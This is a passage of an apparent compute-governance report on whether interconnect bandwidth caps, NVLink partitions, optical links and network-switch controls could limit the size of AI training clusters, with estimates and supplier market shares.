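By these figures, training takes at least 8 to 16 times as much memory as inference for the same model. The figures exclude activations during training and the stored data of conversations during inference. The 72 GPUs of a Rubin rack have 20.7 TB of memory in total. That is easily enough to serve Kimi K3, whose 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 TB at 8 bits, but not enough to hold its ordinary training state, which would take up about 45 TB.

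Lucid's design relies on this difference to keep large training runs from fitting into a single pod. The margin is narrower than in the table, because a pod needs spare memory for conversations and can use memory outside the GPUs. Streaming DiLoCo needs only one fragment's share of the outer state in GPU memory at a time and can keep the rest in the server's main memory. For a model with 100 billion parameters, this cuts the extra GPU memory from two thirds to about 2%. Covenant-72B's participants similarly moved parts of the training state out of GPU memory when they didn't need them.

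Some methods divide the model between groups, which exchange activations, so no group needs a complete copy. Epoch AI points out that this takes less communication relative to computation as models get wider. If a layer's width doubles, the activations for each token also double, but the arithmetic roughly quadruples, so the groups send about half as much data per operation.

The company Pluralis has also found a way to compress the activations by up to 100 times. According to *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, a 2026 opinion piece in Fair Observer, it trained an 8-billion-parameter model in June 2026 on thousands of mixed GPUs, including gaming cards. Memory is therefore not an absolute barrier, but the evidence for this comes from models much smaller than Covenant-72B.

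### Reinforcement learning

The case for caps assumes that training means pre-training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely.

Generating the attempts is inference. Updating the weights takes more arithmetic per token than a single pass through the model, but Epoch AI notes that generation takes more GPU-hours because it depends on memory speed. The GPUs that generate text don't need to exchange gradients with each other. They send text to the training GPUs and receive new weights from time to time. In asynchronous versions, they can keep generating with weights two to five updates old while the new ones arrive.

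The largest decentralised example that Epoch AI found is INTELLECT-2, for which Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 nodes to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. The machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those doing the training, so most of the work produced network traffic like that of ordinary inference. A cap that prevented anyone from pre-training a new model might still let an operator make an existing one considerably more capable.

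Sarbakysh and Moskvin support caps but concede that caps "may not be effective" against reinforcement learning or LoRA. They leave a full analysis to future work, including how much capability an operator could gain with these methods.

Caps would still have some effect on reinforcement learning, because the machines that generate text need new weights. For a 671-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, each full update is 1.3 TB, which would take between three hours and four months to deliver under the caps proposed so far. LoRA largely removes this obstacle because its updates are much smaller, and the obstacle doesn't arise when generation and training both fit inside one pod.

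Sarbakysh and Moskvin also suggest combining caps with other checks. One is a network tap that records what a server receives and produces, so that a separate cluster can repeat some of the work and compare the results. If an operator secretly changed a model's weights, its recorded answers might not match those of the declared version. But this check requires the verifier to examine the content of the pods' traffic, while a cap only requires measuring its volume.

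## Nvidia's NVLink racks and the move to optical links

If groups of chips can train for long stretches without synchronising, a limit on the links between groups achieves less, and more depends on what one group can do alone. In Nvidia's current systems, each group is a rack of 72 GPUs connected by NVLink. Nvidia's software can already split this rack into smaller groups that cannot reach each other over NVLink, so a peer cap of the kind RAND studied exists in commercial hardware, although the rack's owner controls the cap.

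### One hop between any two GPUs

The Vera Rubin NVL72 has 18 compute trays with four GPUs each and nine switch trays with four NVLink switch chips each. Copper cables at the back of the rack connect the compute trays to the switch trays. The German hardware site Hardwareluxx reports in *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* that each GPU has 36 NVLink connections. The rack has 36 switch chips, so each GPU has enough connections for one link to every switch chip. Nvidia describes the same pattern in its older DGX-2 server, where each GPU has one link to each of the six switches on its board.

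Each piece of data therefore passes through only one switch chip on its way from one GPU to another, whether the two GPUs are in the same tray or at opposite ends of the rack. To reach full speed, a GPU spreads its data over all 36 switch chips.

A limit in the switch chips would have to hold on all 36 of them. Nvidia now lists 3 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth per GPU, counting both directions, which is about 42 GB/s per link in each direction. If an operator removed the limit from a single switch chip, any two GPUs in the rack could exchange data through it at about 42 GB/s, not far below the 50 GB/s of the InfiniBand cards that DeepSeek used.

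Nvidia originally promised 3.6 TB/s for NVLink. Hardwareluxx reports that the signals were not clean enough at the planned 56 GHz, so Nvidia lowered the frequency to 47 GHz. NVLink is now 7.5 times as fast as a GPU's ConnectX-9 cards, instead of nine times.

The rack is in mass production. Nvidia earned nearly $20 billion in revenue from the Vera Rubin platform in its first quarter of production shipments, which ended in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). An Nvidia executive later said the company was making more than 1,000 racks a month, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC*. That is at least 72,000 GPUs a month.

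### From 8 GPUs to 72 and the plans for more

Any limit on the size of the fast group has to define what counts as one GPU. Customers buy packages, the units that manufacturers mount on a board. A package can contain several dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. An H100 has one compute die, while Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, have two.

Nvidia has counted both ways, and two of its product names have changed their meaning as a result:

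- **NVL144** was the name of the current Vera Rubin rack in 2025, as in StorageReview's *NVIDIA Offers a Preview of What’s Next for Gigawatt-Scale AI Factories*. It counted two dies in each of the 72 packages. The name now belongs to a planned rack called Kyber, with 144 packages.
- **NVL576** was a single rack drawing 600 kilowatts when Data Center Dynamics reported its announcement in March 2025. heise online's *Kyber Rack* (2026) explains the number as 144 packages with four dies each. The name now refers to eight racks joined by optical links, with 72 packages in each.

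The table counts packages and compute dies separately. The last column gives the status in December 2026.

| NVLink domain | Packages | Compute dies | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGX-2 (V100) | 16 | 16 | older product |
| Eight-GPU H100 server | 8 | 8 | in use |
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 144 | in use |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 144 | shipping |
| Kyber NVL144 (Rubin Ultra) | 144 | 288, or 576 as first planned | announced, reportedly delayed to 2028 |
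| NVL576 (Rubin Ultra, eight racks) | 576 | 1,152, or 2,304 as first planned | announced, likely to be late |
| NVL1152 (Feynman) | 1,152 if the name counts packages | not known | announced for the 2028 generation |

The DGX-2 joined two boards of eight GPUs, but Nvidia did not support NVLink connections between two boards in the H100 generation, which reduced the NVLink domain from 16 GPUs to eight. The domain grew to 72 GPUs in the next generation, when Nvidia moved the switches out of the server and into the rack.

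The next increase is in doubt. In July 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) reported SemiAnalysis's claim that Kyber would arrive more than a year late because of problems manufacturing its circuit board. The board replaces the copper cables and measures nearly a square metre. Trade analyses describe it as having 78 layers. A cabled version of Kyber would need more than 20,000 cables.

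Tom's Hardware also reports that Nvidia cancelled a stopgap that would have joined two current racks back to back, and that Nvidia reduced Rubin Ultra from four dies per package to two. If this is right, the largest Rubin Ultra domain in 2027 may still have only 72 packages. Nvidia replied that its roadmap was "intact" but did not say whether it meant the original roadmap.

The choice of unit affects how much a rule permits. Under a limit of 72 packages, Nvidia could have doubled the silicon in a domain by selling the four-die Rubin Ultra. A limit of 144 dies would have prevented that, but dies get faster with each generation. A limit on the domain's total computing power or memory would be more durable than either.

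### How Nvidia's software divides a rack

Nvidia (2025), in its guide to partitioning GB200 racks, defines a partition as a subset of GPUs inside a "hardware isolation boundary". The main program that manages partitions is the Fabric Manager. It works with a subnet manager, adapted from Nvidia's InfiniBand switches, and a controller that receives commands from the administrator. Setting up partitions involves four steps:

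1. When the rack starts, the Fabric Manager finds and configures the GPUs and switches.
2. By default, it puts all GPUs into one partition, so that each can reach every other. The administrator can turn this default off, and then no GPU can share memory with any other over NVLink.
3. The administrator creates a partition and lists the GPUs that belong to it.
4. The software sets routes and network addresses on the GPUs so that reads and writes of each other's memory stay inside the partition.

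A GPU can belong to only one partition at a time, partitions do not share links, and a partition cannot extend beyond the NVLink domain. Within these limits, the administrator can combine GPUs freely, from 72 partitions of one GPU to one partition of 72.

The administrator can identify the GPUs in a partition by location or by a 64-bit number that each GPU receives during manufacture. A partition defined by location consists of whichever GPUs are in the listed slots, while one defined by number keeps the same GPUs when a technician moves them to other slots.

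RAND's fixed set has no easy way to replace broken chips, and either kind of list could help with this. A list of locations limits the number of GPUs in the group without specifying which ones. A technician could replace a failed tray, and the new GPUs would join the same partition without enlarging it. A list of manufacturing numbers is closer to the original idea of a pre-authorised set, but someone has to approve each replacement.

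The software also detects some wiring changes. It reports an error and blocks partition commands if it finds an extra rack in the domain or two racks with the same serial number. It also blocks these commands when links between switches are connected wrongly. These checks exist to catch installation mistakes, but a verifier would want to know about the same changes.

All of this restricts tenants, who rent GPUs or run jobs on them. The administrator can change or delete a partition with a few commands, and on a company's own cluster the administrator works for the operator. *Topology-Aware Multi-GPU VM Placement* (Denneman, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for Nvidia's eight-GPU servers, where the hypervisor, the software that divides a server into virtual machines, activates the partitions through the Fabric Manager.

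Partitions are also optional. Nvidia advises customers to check whether they need them, because the scheduler that assigns jobs to GPUs often provides enough isolation.

### Putting the partitions under outside control

An outside party could set the cap only if Nvidia changed who can give the commands. The hardware already does most of what a peer cap inside a rack requires, so the changes would mainly concern authority and proof:

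- The rack would have to start with the default partition off, and the operator must not be able to turn it back on.
- The control software would accept a new partition only if the verifier had signed it.
- The GPUs would have to check the signature too. The software sets part of the routing on the GPUs, so an operator who replaced the control software could otherwise send them new routes.
- Each GPU would need to prove its identity with a private key. A manufacturing number alone is easy to copy into a false report.
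- The rack would have to produce a signed statement of its active partitions, so that the verifier could check them from outside.

Nvidia might be able to make some of these changes in firmware. A check inside the GPU would be harder to add if existing chips have no protected place for it, and it is unclear from the published guide whether they do. Encrypted NVLink could add a second barrier if GPUs outside the partition were denied the keys.

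It is also uncertain how strong the isolation is. Nvidia built it for shared data centres, where the attacker is a tenant without access to the switch trays or the control software. An operator has access to both, and physical possession of the rack. Evidence that partitions keep tenants apart would therefore not show much about how well they would hold against the operator.

### Linking GPUs without a switch

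Nvidia's GPUs can communicate over NVLink without a switch. Nvidia sells a smaller Rubin system, the NVL4, in which an NVLink bridge connects four GPUs. Denneman also describes GPUs on ordinary plug-in cards that connect directly over NVLink, where the management software only has to identify which GPUs are linked.

In a bridged system, the wiring determines which GPUs can communicate over NVLink, making the group a physical version of the fixed set. The operator cannot enlarge the group with a command and would need a different bridge or board.

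Building a larger group without switches would be possible in principle, but difficult. A Rubin GPU with 36 links could connect directly to 36 others, with 42 GB/s in each direction to each one, or use 18 links to each of two neighbours in a ring. Someone would have to design the boards and cables, and the GPU's firmware would have to support the layout. Copper also limits how far apart the GPUs can be. Most operators would find it much easier to leave the NVLink groups as they are and connect them through network cards.

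### Why a limit on NVLink does not limit the cluster

Racks normally connect to each other through their NICs, and NVLink partitions do not affect that traffic. Nvidia lists 0.45 TB/s of network bandwidth per GPU and 32.4 TB/s for the whole rack, counting both directions. The ConnectX-9 cards provide 0.4 TB/s per GPU. The remaining 0.05 TB/s matches a quarter of the bandwidth of a BlueField-4 DPU, which four GPUs in a tray share. A verifier who capped only the ConnectX-9 cards would therefore leave the DPU's connection open.

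The table compares NVLink domains of 8 and 72 GPUs to estimate how much a small domain slows training for a model with 70 billion parameters on about 8,000 Rubin GPUs. The estimate assumes that each step covers 16 million tokens, about as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, and that the GPUs achieve 40% of their 16-bit peak. Both cases use the two-stage method of summing gradients, with the NICs running at their full port speed of 200 GB/s in each direction.

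| Part of one training step | Domains of 8 | Domains of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 0.53 seconds | 0.53 seconds |
| Summing inside the domain, over NVLink | 0.16 seconds | 0.18 seconds |
| Summing between domains, through the NICs | 0.17 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| Total if nothing overlaps | 0.86 seconds | 0.73 seconds |

In a cluster that stays at 8,000 GPUs, cutting the NVLink domain from 72 GPUs to eight makes each step about 18% longer, or less if the chips keep computing while they communicate.

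These times are rough. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Making Protocol Effects Explicit*, tested a simple estimate based on startup delay, message size and bandwidth on eight H200 GPUs. The estimate was 38.6% too low for a 256-megabyte all-reduce, partly because it ignored how the network handles individual packets. A larger delay would affect both columns, so the conclusion is more reliable than the exact figures.

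Nvidia warns that performance "drops sharply" when a job crosses the boundary of an NVLink domain, and its scheduling software keeps each job inside one domain where possible. Smaller domains would slow tensor and expert parallelism the most, though DeepSeek managed with domains of eight chips.

Nvidia itself may soon sell a large system with small NVLink domains. Hardwareluxx's *Rubin CPX soll nun doch Anfang 2027 kommen* (2026) reports a claim by the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo that Nvidia will offer installations of 64 to 256 Rubin CPX chips from early 2027. NVLink would connect only the eight chips in each tray, and Ethernet would carry all other traffic. Nvidia has not confirmed the design, and it intends the chip for processing long prompts, not for training. Even so, the layout shows that an NVLink limit would do little to restrict the total size of an installation.

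To restrict the cluster, a rule would have to limit scale-out bandwidth as well. Lucid's proposed cap of 1 Gb/s per rack in each direction would reduce the Vera Rubin rack's outside bandwidth by a factor of about 130,000.

### How co-packaged optics works

Electrical signals weaken and blur as they travel through copper, and faster signals degrade over shorter distances. Copper works inside a rack, but links between racks usually need optical fibre. In a conventional switch, the signal crosses a circuit board from the switch chip to a port. A pluggable module in the port converts it to light, and another module converts it back at the far end. Many modules contain a signal processor that repairs the damage from crossing the board.

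Co-packaged optics moves the conversion between electrical and optical signals next to the switch chip. Small optical engines sit in the same package, so the electrical signal travels only a very short distance. Lasers outside the package supply steady light through a fibre. In the optical engine, tiny ring-shaped modulators vary the light to encode the data, and another fibre carries the light away. For incoming data, detectors in the package turn the light back into an electrical signal.

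Nvidia says this reduces signal loss from about 22 decibels to about 4, which means about 40% of the signal's power arrives instead of less than 1%. That is a 63-fold increase, which accounts for Nvidia's claim of up to 64 times better signal integrity. The switch also no longer needs separate signal processors, and Nvidia claims about five times better power efficiency for the network.

Co-packaged optics have reached scale-out switches first. Nvidia has announced two Ethernet switches that use them, one with 128 ports of 800 Gb/s and one with 512. Counterpoint Research also describes an InfiniBand version, the Quantum-X800 Q3450-LD. Nvidia planned to release the InfiniBand switch in early 2026 and the Ethernet switches later that year. Broadcom, the other main supplier of such chips, announced in October 2025 that early customers were receiving its Tomahawk 6 Davisson, an Ethernet switch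 chip with co-packaged optics and 102.4 Tb/s of bandwidth. It is less clear how many large AI clusters already rely on these products.

Scale-up links are further behind in the move to optics. The NVLink connections in the racks Nvidia ships today are copper. In its account of Nvidia's spring conference, SemiAnalysis (2026) reported that NVLink would first use co-packaged optics in the NVL576 and NVL1152 systems. By July, according to Tom's Hardware, SemiAnalysis did not expect an NVLink switch with co-packaged optics to be fully ready for production before the Feynman generation, which is planned for 2028 according to Counterpoint Research.

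### Fast groups larger than a rack

Optical NVLink would remove the main physical reason for keeping an NVLink domain within one rack. A domain can already cover two racks, as in a version of the GB200 system that Nvidia documents, which has 36 GPUs in each rack and direct links between the racks' switches. Nvidia has announced a product that uses optics to extend a domain to eight racks, but domains that fill a hall are conjecture.

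Larger domains would weaken bandwidth caps that treat the domain as one pod, because more training would fit inside each pod. A domain of eight racks, each with the memory of today's Vera Rubin system, would have 166 TB of GPU memory. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, that would hold the training state of a model with about 10 trillion parameters, not counting working memory. Lucid assumes only 8 bytes per parameter in its example of a 60-trillion-parameter model, which therefore needs 480 TB. That model would take 24 separate Rubin racks but only three of the larger domains.

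The domain would also have considerable computing power. A Rubin GPU's 16-bit peak is about four times that of the H800s on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model. If 576 Rubin GPUs ran at the same share of their peak as the H800s did, they could repeat the main training stage in about seven weeks. A single rack of 72 would need just over a year. A cap on outside bandwidth would not slow either run, because all the communication would take place over NVLink.

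A regulator could respond by capping traffic between partitions of a large domain, or by defining a pod as a fixed amount of memory and computing power. Both would require control over the NVLink switches or GPUs. A larger domain would also be harder to inspect. In today's rack, the NVLink cables stay inside one cabinet, which an inspector could seal. In an eight-rack domain, fibres would run between cabinets, and the inspector would need to know that none of them led to a ninth cabinet.

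### Fewer modules to inspect or replace

Pluggable modules are convenient for a verifier because an inspector can count them, record their serial numbers or, if the switch supports it, replace an 800 Gb/s module with a slower one. A designer could also put a bandwidth limiter in the same position. But an operator can swap the original module back within moments, so the verifier would have to seal the ports or check them often.

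The 1,024-chip hall from the RAND case has 1,024 links from NICs to leaf switches and another 1,024 from leaf switches to spine switches. If every link used fibre, there would be 4,096 modules, one at each end of each link. Switches with co-packaged optics would eliminate 3,072 of them. The 1,024 at the NICs would remain, because Nvidia's announced products put the optics in the switches and not in the network cards.

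This effect is already beginning in scale-out networks, since the switches are now products. Pluggable modules won't disappear soon, though. Hardwareluxx reports that even the planned Rubin CPX installations would use pluggable optical connections between their groups of 64 chips.

A verifier would still have access to the fibre. A splitter can divert part of the light to a monitoring device, whether the light comes from a module or the switch package. A limiter is harder to add because it has to receive the data, hold some of it back and send the rest on as light again. It would need its own transceivers, and the operator could route a fibre around it.

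A co-packaged port cannot send without light from an external laser, so an inspector could in principle remove or seal the lasers for certain ports. This is conjecture, and the method would only turn ports on or off, not set a precise speed. The switch maker could also disable optical engines before sale. That limit would be harder to undo than a change of module, but the manufacturer would have to do what an inspector could now do by installing slow modules.

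### Optical links directly from the AI chip

The largest change would come if manufacturers put optical engines into the AI chip's package. A fibre could then connect two GPUs across a hall without a NIC or a packet switch between them. This remains conjecture for Nvidia GPUs. The company's optical plans concern switches and the connections between racks. Even a GPU with built-in optics could still send all its data through an NVLink switch.

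An evader could benefit substantially. Suppose that 8,000 future GPUs formed a ring, each with the same 1.5 TB/s in each direction as Rubin's NVLink and half its links leading to each neighbour. They could send data around the ring both ways at once. Transferring the gradients of a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 0.19 seconds, plus the delay of each hop, compared with 1.4 seconds for the same ring through today's NICs.

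Physical control of the fibres is the only way to enforce a peer cap on such a ring from outside the chips. Otherwise, the GPU would have to enforce the cap by checking which device is at the other end before it opened the link. Nvidia would then make the part that enforces the limit, and the operator could not avoid it by buying another company's switches. An operator could still buy another company's AI chips, so those would need the same check.

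## InfiniBand and Ethernet fabrics and who makes AI switch chips

A limit on NVLink would still let AI chips connect through network cards, which usually attach to InfiniBand or Ethernet packet switches. A cluster needs far fewer of these switches than AI chips, and only a few companies design the chips inside them, so a regulator might try to limit cluster size by restricting the switches.

### How many switches a cluster needs

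The basic layout is a leaf-and-spine network with two tiers. Suppose every switch has k ports. To give all endpoints full bandwidth, the operator uses half the ports on each leaf switch for NICs and the other half for links to the spine switches, one link to each. This takes k/2 spine switches. Each spine switch also has k ports and can therefore reach k leaf switches. The largest possible network has

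$$\text{endpoints} = k \times \frac{k}{2} = \frac{k^2}{2}, \qquad \text{switches} = k + \frac{k}{2} = \frac{3k}{2}$$

The formula gives 2,048 endpoints for the 64-port switches that DeepSeek used, which matches DeepSeek's figure for each of its eight parallel networks. The best current switch chips carry 102.4 Tb/s, which an operator can divide into 512 ports of 200 Gb/s. A two-tier network of 768 such switches (512 leaf and 256 spine) connects 131,072 endpoints.

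A 200 Gb/s port is slow for a modern AI chip, but operators can compensate by building several identical networks, called planes, and connecting each NIC to all of them. *Thor Ultra NIC for AI and HPC Network Infrastructures* (Shah, 2026) describes a Broadcom card that can split its 800 Gb/s into four 200 Gb/s ports and spread packets over up to eight planes. Nvidia's Spectrum-6 switches also support planes in hardware, according to *NVIDIA-Aktie im Blick* (Maier, 2026). Connecting the same 131,072 GPUs with four planes takes 4 × 768 = 3,072 switches.

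The table compares networks built from 102.4 Tb/s chips.

| Network | Bandwidth per GPU | Most GPUs | Switches | GPUs per switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plane, two tiers, 512 ports | 200 Gb/s | 131,072 | 768 | 171 |
| Four planes, two tiers, 512 ports | 800 Gb/s | 131,072 | 3,072 | 43 |
| One plane, two tiers, 128 ports | 800 Gb/s | 8,192 | 192 | 43 |
| One plane, three tiers, 128 ports | 800 Gb/s | 524,288 | 20,480 | 26 |

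Planes save hardware because they avoid a third tier of switches. Connecting 131,072 GPUs with undivided 800 Gb/s ports would take three tiers and 5,120 switches, two thirds more than with four planes.

In a smaller cluster with two tiers of switches, each connection uses three switch ports: one for the NIC and one at each end of the link between leaf and spine. A cluster of N GPUs with bandwidth B each therefore needs about 3 × N × B / C switches, where C is the capacity of each switch chip.

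A cost estimate by AMD lists 1,000 leaf and 500 spine switches for 32,000 GPUs, which matches the rule for 1.6 Tb/s per GPU. But at AMD's price of $66,336 per switch, its $50 million total would buy only about 750. The number of switches is therefore uncertain by a factor of two, but either way a cluster needs only one for every 21 to 43 GPUs.

### What the small numbers mean for tracking

A verifier could keep a register of 3,072 switches more easily than one of 131,072 GPUs. But an evader would also need few switches, since a hidden cluster of 8,192 GPUs with 200 Gb/s each would take 48 of the best current kind. Manufacturers shipped more than a million 1.6 Tb/s ports in the third quarter of 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *全球AI後端乙太網路交換器3Q26銷售額倍增 1.6T出貨破百萬埠* (2026). At 64 ports per chip, that is about 15,600 switch chips, and the hidden cluster would need about 0.3% of them.

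The number of switches also doesn't determine the number of GPUs. An operator who accepts less bandwidth between leaf switches can use 448 of a leaf's 512 ports for NICs and only 64 for the spine, a ratio of 7:1. Two tiers then connect 229,376 endpoints with 576 switches, which is 75% more endpoints and a quarter fewer switches than with an even split of ports. Meta used the same ratio in the top tier of its Llama 3 network.

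An operator using low-communication training could manage with even less. A single 512-port switch could give one 200 Gb/s link to each of 512 Vera Rubin racks, which together contain 36,864 GPUs. Exchanging the gradients of a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 11 seconds, which would add little to training time if the racks synchronise only once every few hundred steps. Model quality would probably suffer with so many separate groups, but the operator could buy a few more switches and combine racks into larger groups. Even one missing switch could matter, so a register would have to be nearly complete.

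### Partition keys in InfiniBand

InfiniBand and Ethernet can already isolate groups of machines from each other. InfiniBand relies on a central program, the subnet manager, which can run on a switch, a server or a separate appliance. It finds every device on the network, assigns each an address and writes the tables switches use to forward packets. A new device cannot exchange ordinary data until the subnet manager has configured it.

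The subnet manager also divides the network into partitions:

1. The administrator lists the members of each partition, using the 64-bit number that identifies each port.
2. The subnet manager writes a 16-bit partition key into a table at each member's port. Fifteen bits identify the partition, and the remaining bit marks the port as a full or limited member.
3. The sending NIC puts the key into every packet.
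4. The receiving NIC compares the key with its own table and discards the packet if there is no match. It also discards packets between two limited members, which may communicate only with full members.

Switches can also check the partition keys, so a forbidden packet never reaches the receiving NIC. In the 1,024-chip hall from the RAND case, 16 keys would separate the 16 pods.

Despite its name, a partition key is a label, not a secret. Whoever controls the subnet manager can put any port into any partition. A separate 64-bit management key prevents a second subnet manager from taking over the devices, but this key crosses the network unencrypted. In an ordinary cluster, the operator chooses it.

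InfiniBand's 16-bit addresses also limit each subnet to 49,151 devices, including switches. Operators can build larger clusters by connecting several subnets with routers or by putting GPUs on separate parallel networks, as DeepSeek did.

### Virtual networks and access lists in Ethernet

An Ethernet network does not need a subnet manager. Each switch runs its own operating system and follows its own settings, which a central controller usually distributes. The oldest form of isolation is the virtual LAN, where a 12-bit number on each packet shows which network it belongs to, allowing about 4,000 separate networks.

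Large data centres often use VXLAN, which identifies each virtual network by a 24-bit number and so allows about 16 million of them. A leaf switch wraps each packet in an outer packet that carries this number. The leaf switch at the other end removes the wrapper and delivers the packet only to ports that belong to the same virtual network. Cisco's *High-Performance AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes switches that do this in hardware to separate customers, workloads and storage.

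Access lists, which filter traffic by address, are a simpler tool that could enforce a cap on the switches or NICs of the 1,024-chip hall. The Broadcom card that Shah describes has access lists and can limit the data rate of a port or a single connection, so it has basic forms of both a peer cap and a bandwidth cap.

### Who holds the settings

As with NVLink partitions, the operator's administrator can change all these settings at any time. Cisco sells one management program that customers run on their own premises and another that works through the cloud. The cloud version is closer to outside control because a service outside the data centre helps manage the switches, but that service is designed to carry out the customer's instructions. A verifier could rely on it only if it rejected some of those instructions and the switches accepted settings from no other source.

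The verifier would also need evidence of what each device is doing. Shah's card starts only with authenticated firmware and supports attestation, using an identifier unique to the device. This can show that the card is genuine and that nobody has replaced its firmware. But the access list is a setting that an operator could change without touching the firmware. The signed attestation would have to include the active list and rate limit, and the card would have to produce new attestations regularly because the operator could change the settings after each one.

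A third requirement is a complete inventory. InfiniBand helps somewhat, since the subnet manager has to find every device to configure it. But each manager covers only its own subnet, so an operator could connect the same servers to a second network with its own subnet manager, and the first manager would not report the second network.

Planes make this problem harder. If a verifier controlled three of four planes, each GPU would still have 200 Gb/s through the fourth, half the bandwidth that each of DeepSeek's GPUs had. Inspectors would therefore have to count the ports leaving each server.

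### Four layers of suppliers

A finished switch usually involves several companies, and each could contribute something different to a limit.

| Layer | Main examples | Possible contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Broadcom, Nvidia, Marvell, Cisco; Huawei and Centec in China | Build filters, rate limits and secret keys into the silicon |
| Foundry | TSMC | Report how many chips it makes for each designer |
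| Box builder | Celestica, Quanta, Inspur, Arista, Cisco, Nvidia | Record serial numbers and customers |
| Network software | SONiC, the box builders' own systems, customers' own systems | Apply the settings and report them |

Nvidia and Cisco design chips and sell complete switches with their own software. Broadcom and Marvell mostly sell chips to other companies. Arista, an American company, sells switches under its own name that mainly use Broadcom chips. Most of the largest cloud companies buy unbranded switches from manufacturers such as Quanta, Celestica and Inspur, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Analysis Ethernet Gains on InfiniBand in Data Center Connectivity Market* (2026). The cloud companies run these switches on SONiC, an open-source operating system that Microsoft started, or on a system of their own.

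Chip manufacturing is the most concentrated layer of the supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan will make Cisco's newest switch chip, the G300, with its 3-nanometre process, according to a news item on the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC's site. Broadcom, Nvidia and Marvell also depend on TSMC for their advanced chips.

### Market shares

Published market figures mostly describe complete switches. The research company IDC estimates that data centres bought $10.0 billion of Ethernet switches in the first quarter of 2026. The shares for Nvidia and Arista come directly from IDC's *NVIDIA Becomes #1 in Datacenter Ethernet Switching* (2026). The other shares are calculated from each company's revenue and the proportion of it that came from data centres.

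| Seller | Share of data-centre Ethernet switch revenue | Switch chips |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 21.5% | its own |
| Arista | 20.7% | mainly Broadcom |
| Cisco | about 18% | mainly its own |
| HPE, including Juniper | about 3% | its own and Broadcom |
| All others, including unbranded switches and Huawei | about 37% | mixed |

These shares change quickly. IDC says Nvidia took first place for the first time in early 2026, but IDC (2025) had already ranked it first in the second quarter of 2025, with a 25.9% share. Its share fell to 11.6% the next quarter, according to *Worldwide Ethernet Switch Market Grew 35.2% in the Third Quarter of 2025* (Butler and Jirovsky, 2025). Large orders for individual clusters may explain part of the swing.

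Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told shareholders in 2026 that the company's Ethernet business was larger than all its competitors' combined, according to Financial Express' *Why Nvidia’s biggest AI win this year may have nothing to do*. IDC's switch figures do not support his claim, though he may have included network cards and cables. An IDC analyst quoted in the same article attributes Nvidia's growth to selling switches and GPUs as one package.

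The back-end networks that connect AI chips to each other are a narrower market, but more relevant to training. Dell'Oro Group, another research company, ranked Celestica first in Ethernet switches for these networks in the second quarter of 2026, followed by Nvidia, Arista and Cisco, according to Lightwave's *Ethernet broadens its lead in AI back-end networks*. Celestica and Nvidia together had half of this market in 2025, according to a Dell'Oro announcement carried by Telecom Ramblings. Celestica builds switches around other companies' chips, so its lead is weak evidence of who controls the chips.

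Broadcom and Marvell, which makes the competing Teralynx line, are missing from both rankings because they sell chips rather than complete switches. The online book The Machine Behind AI estimates that Broadcom's chips are in 70 to 90% of Ethernet switches in cloud data centres, depending on the segment. This is hard to reconcile with IDC's revenue figures, in which Nvidia and Cisco together account for about 39%. If those two used only their own chips, at most 61% would remain for Broadcom and everyone else. The book's estimate may be older or cover only the largest cloud companies. Broadcom is probably still the largest supplier of Ethernet switch chips, but its exact share is uncertain.

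The InfiniBand market is much more concentrated, because Nvidia is practically the only company that sells current switches. A condition on those switches would involve one supplier, but buyers could easily use Ethernet instead. Ethernet accounted for more than two thirds of switch sales for AI clusters in 2025, and Dell'Oro lists Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and xAI among the companies adopting it.

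Less information is available about Chinese suppliers. MarketPublishers' *Global Data Center Ethernet Switch Chips Market Growth 2026-2032* lists Huawei and Centec among switch chip makers, but its summary gives no market shares. According to IDC (2026), Huawei had 5.8% of the whole Ethernet switch market, including office equipment, in early 2026, down from 10.6% in the previous quarter. These are shares of worldwide revenue, so they do not show how much of China's demand domestic chips could meet.

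### UALink, Ethernet and NVLink Fusion

The market for scale-up networks used to be more concentrated than the market for scale-out networks, because Nvidia makes both the NVLink ports on its GPUs and the switches between them. Two kinds of open standard now compete with NVLink.

UALink is a standard for connecting chips so that they can read and write each other's memory. AMD and several large cloud and hardware companies created it. The first version, published in 2025, allows up to 1,024 AI chips in one domain. Any company can design a compatible switch. Astera Labs, Marvell and the start-up Upscale AI have announced chips for scale-up networks, so a limit that depended on one switch maker would soon fail to cover some switches.

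The other approach uses Ethernet inside the rack. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes hardware designs, has a programme for this called ESUN (Ethernet for Scale-Up Networking). Broadcom, AMD, Nvidia and many of their customers take part. AMD's Helios rack combines the two approaches with UALink over Ethernet, which sends UALink's memory operations through Ethernet switches. Each GPU in the rack has 18 separate connections that lead to different switch trays, and the rack keeps working if one path fails. A verifier would therefore need to control all the trays, as with the 36 switch chips in Nvidia's rack.

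Scale-up Ethernet reached volume production in the third quarter of 2026, according to Dell'Oro Group's *AI Back-End Ethernet Sales More Than Double in 3Q2026* (2026). This gives buyers a wider choice of switches, but it doesn't necessarily reduce concentration among chip designers. HPE, for example, built its scale-up switch for Helios around Broadcom's Tomahawk 6, which operators also use between racks. Broadcom could gain much of the market that Nvidia loses.

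The overlap would mean that a regulator could learn less from sales records about what a buyer was building. NVLink switches can only be meant for a scale-up network, whereas an Ethernet switch chip could end up inside a rack, between racks or in a data centre with no AI chips.

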